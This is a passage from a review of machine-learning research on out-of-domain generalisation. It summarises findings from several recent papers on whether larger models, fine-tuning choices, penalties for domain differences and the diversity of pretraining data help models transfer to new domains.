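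Larger models have had mixed results on new domains. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then tested them on 18 experiments absent from the training data. After fine-tuning, the advantage of larger models fell to nearly zero on familiar experiments (0.014 and 0.026 in two comparisons) but remained at 0.104 and 0.172 on new ones. The paper therefore recommends choosing model size for transfer rather than for fit to familiar data. If parameter count measured complexity, this would contradict the advice to use simpler models for new domains.

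*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that larger generative classifiers can do better or worse on unfamiliar data. A generative classifier learns what the inputs with each label look like, then picks the label that best accounts for a new input. Larger versions did better on both familiar and new data for satellite images and online comments. On Camelyon17, a small model did significantly better on data from a new hospital than one 5.5 times as large, which the paper suggests was due to overfitting to limited training data. Ordinary classifiers, which learn only to predict the label, made poor use of extra capacity throughout.

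Other definitions of complexity do not give a simple rule for predicting generalisation either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) measured how many directions language models' internal activations effectively used during pretraining. Checkpoints that generalised well could use many directions or few, even in the same layer.

How fine-tuning starts can matter as much as how far it goes. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes experiments showing that adding a randomly initialised classifier to a pretrained model can distort its features and harm performance on new data. Other experiments found strong generalisation after fine-tuning, but they expressed the task in words and so needed no new classifier. Penalties designed for small networks carry a similar risk. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), forcing CLIP to ignore differences between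 domains can make it forget much of what it learned in pretraining.

Comparisons between pretrained and smaller models also confound complexity with differences in training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the visual domains in CLIP's pretraining data and found that their diversity was critical for performance on unseen domains. In the bounds, more varied pretraining corresponds to better starting weights or to more training domains.
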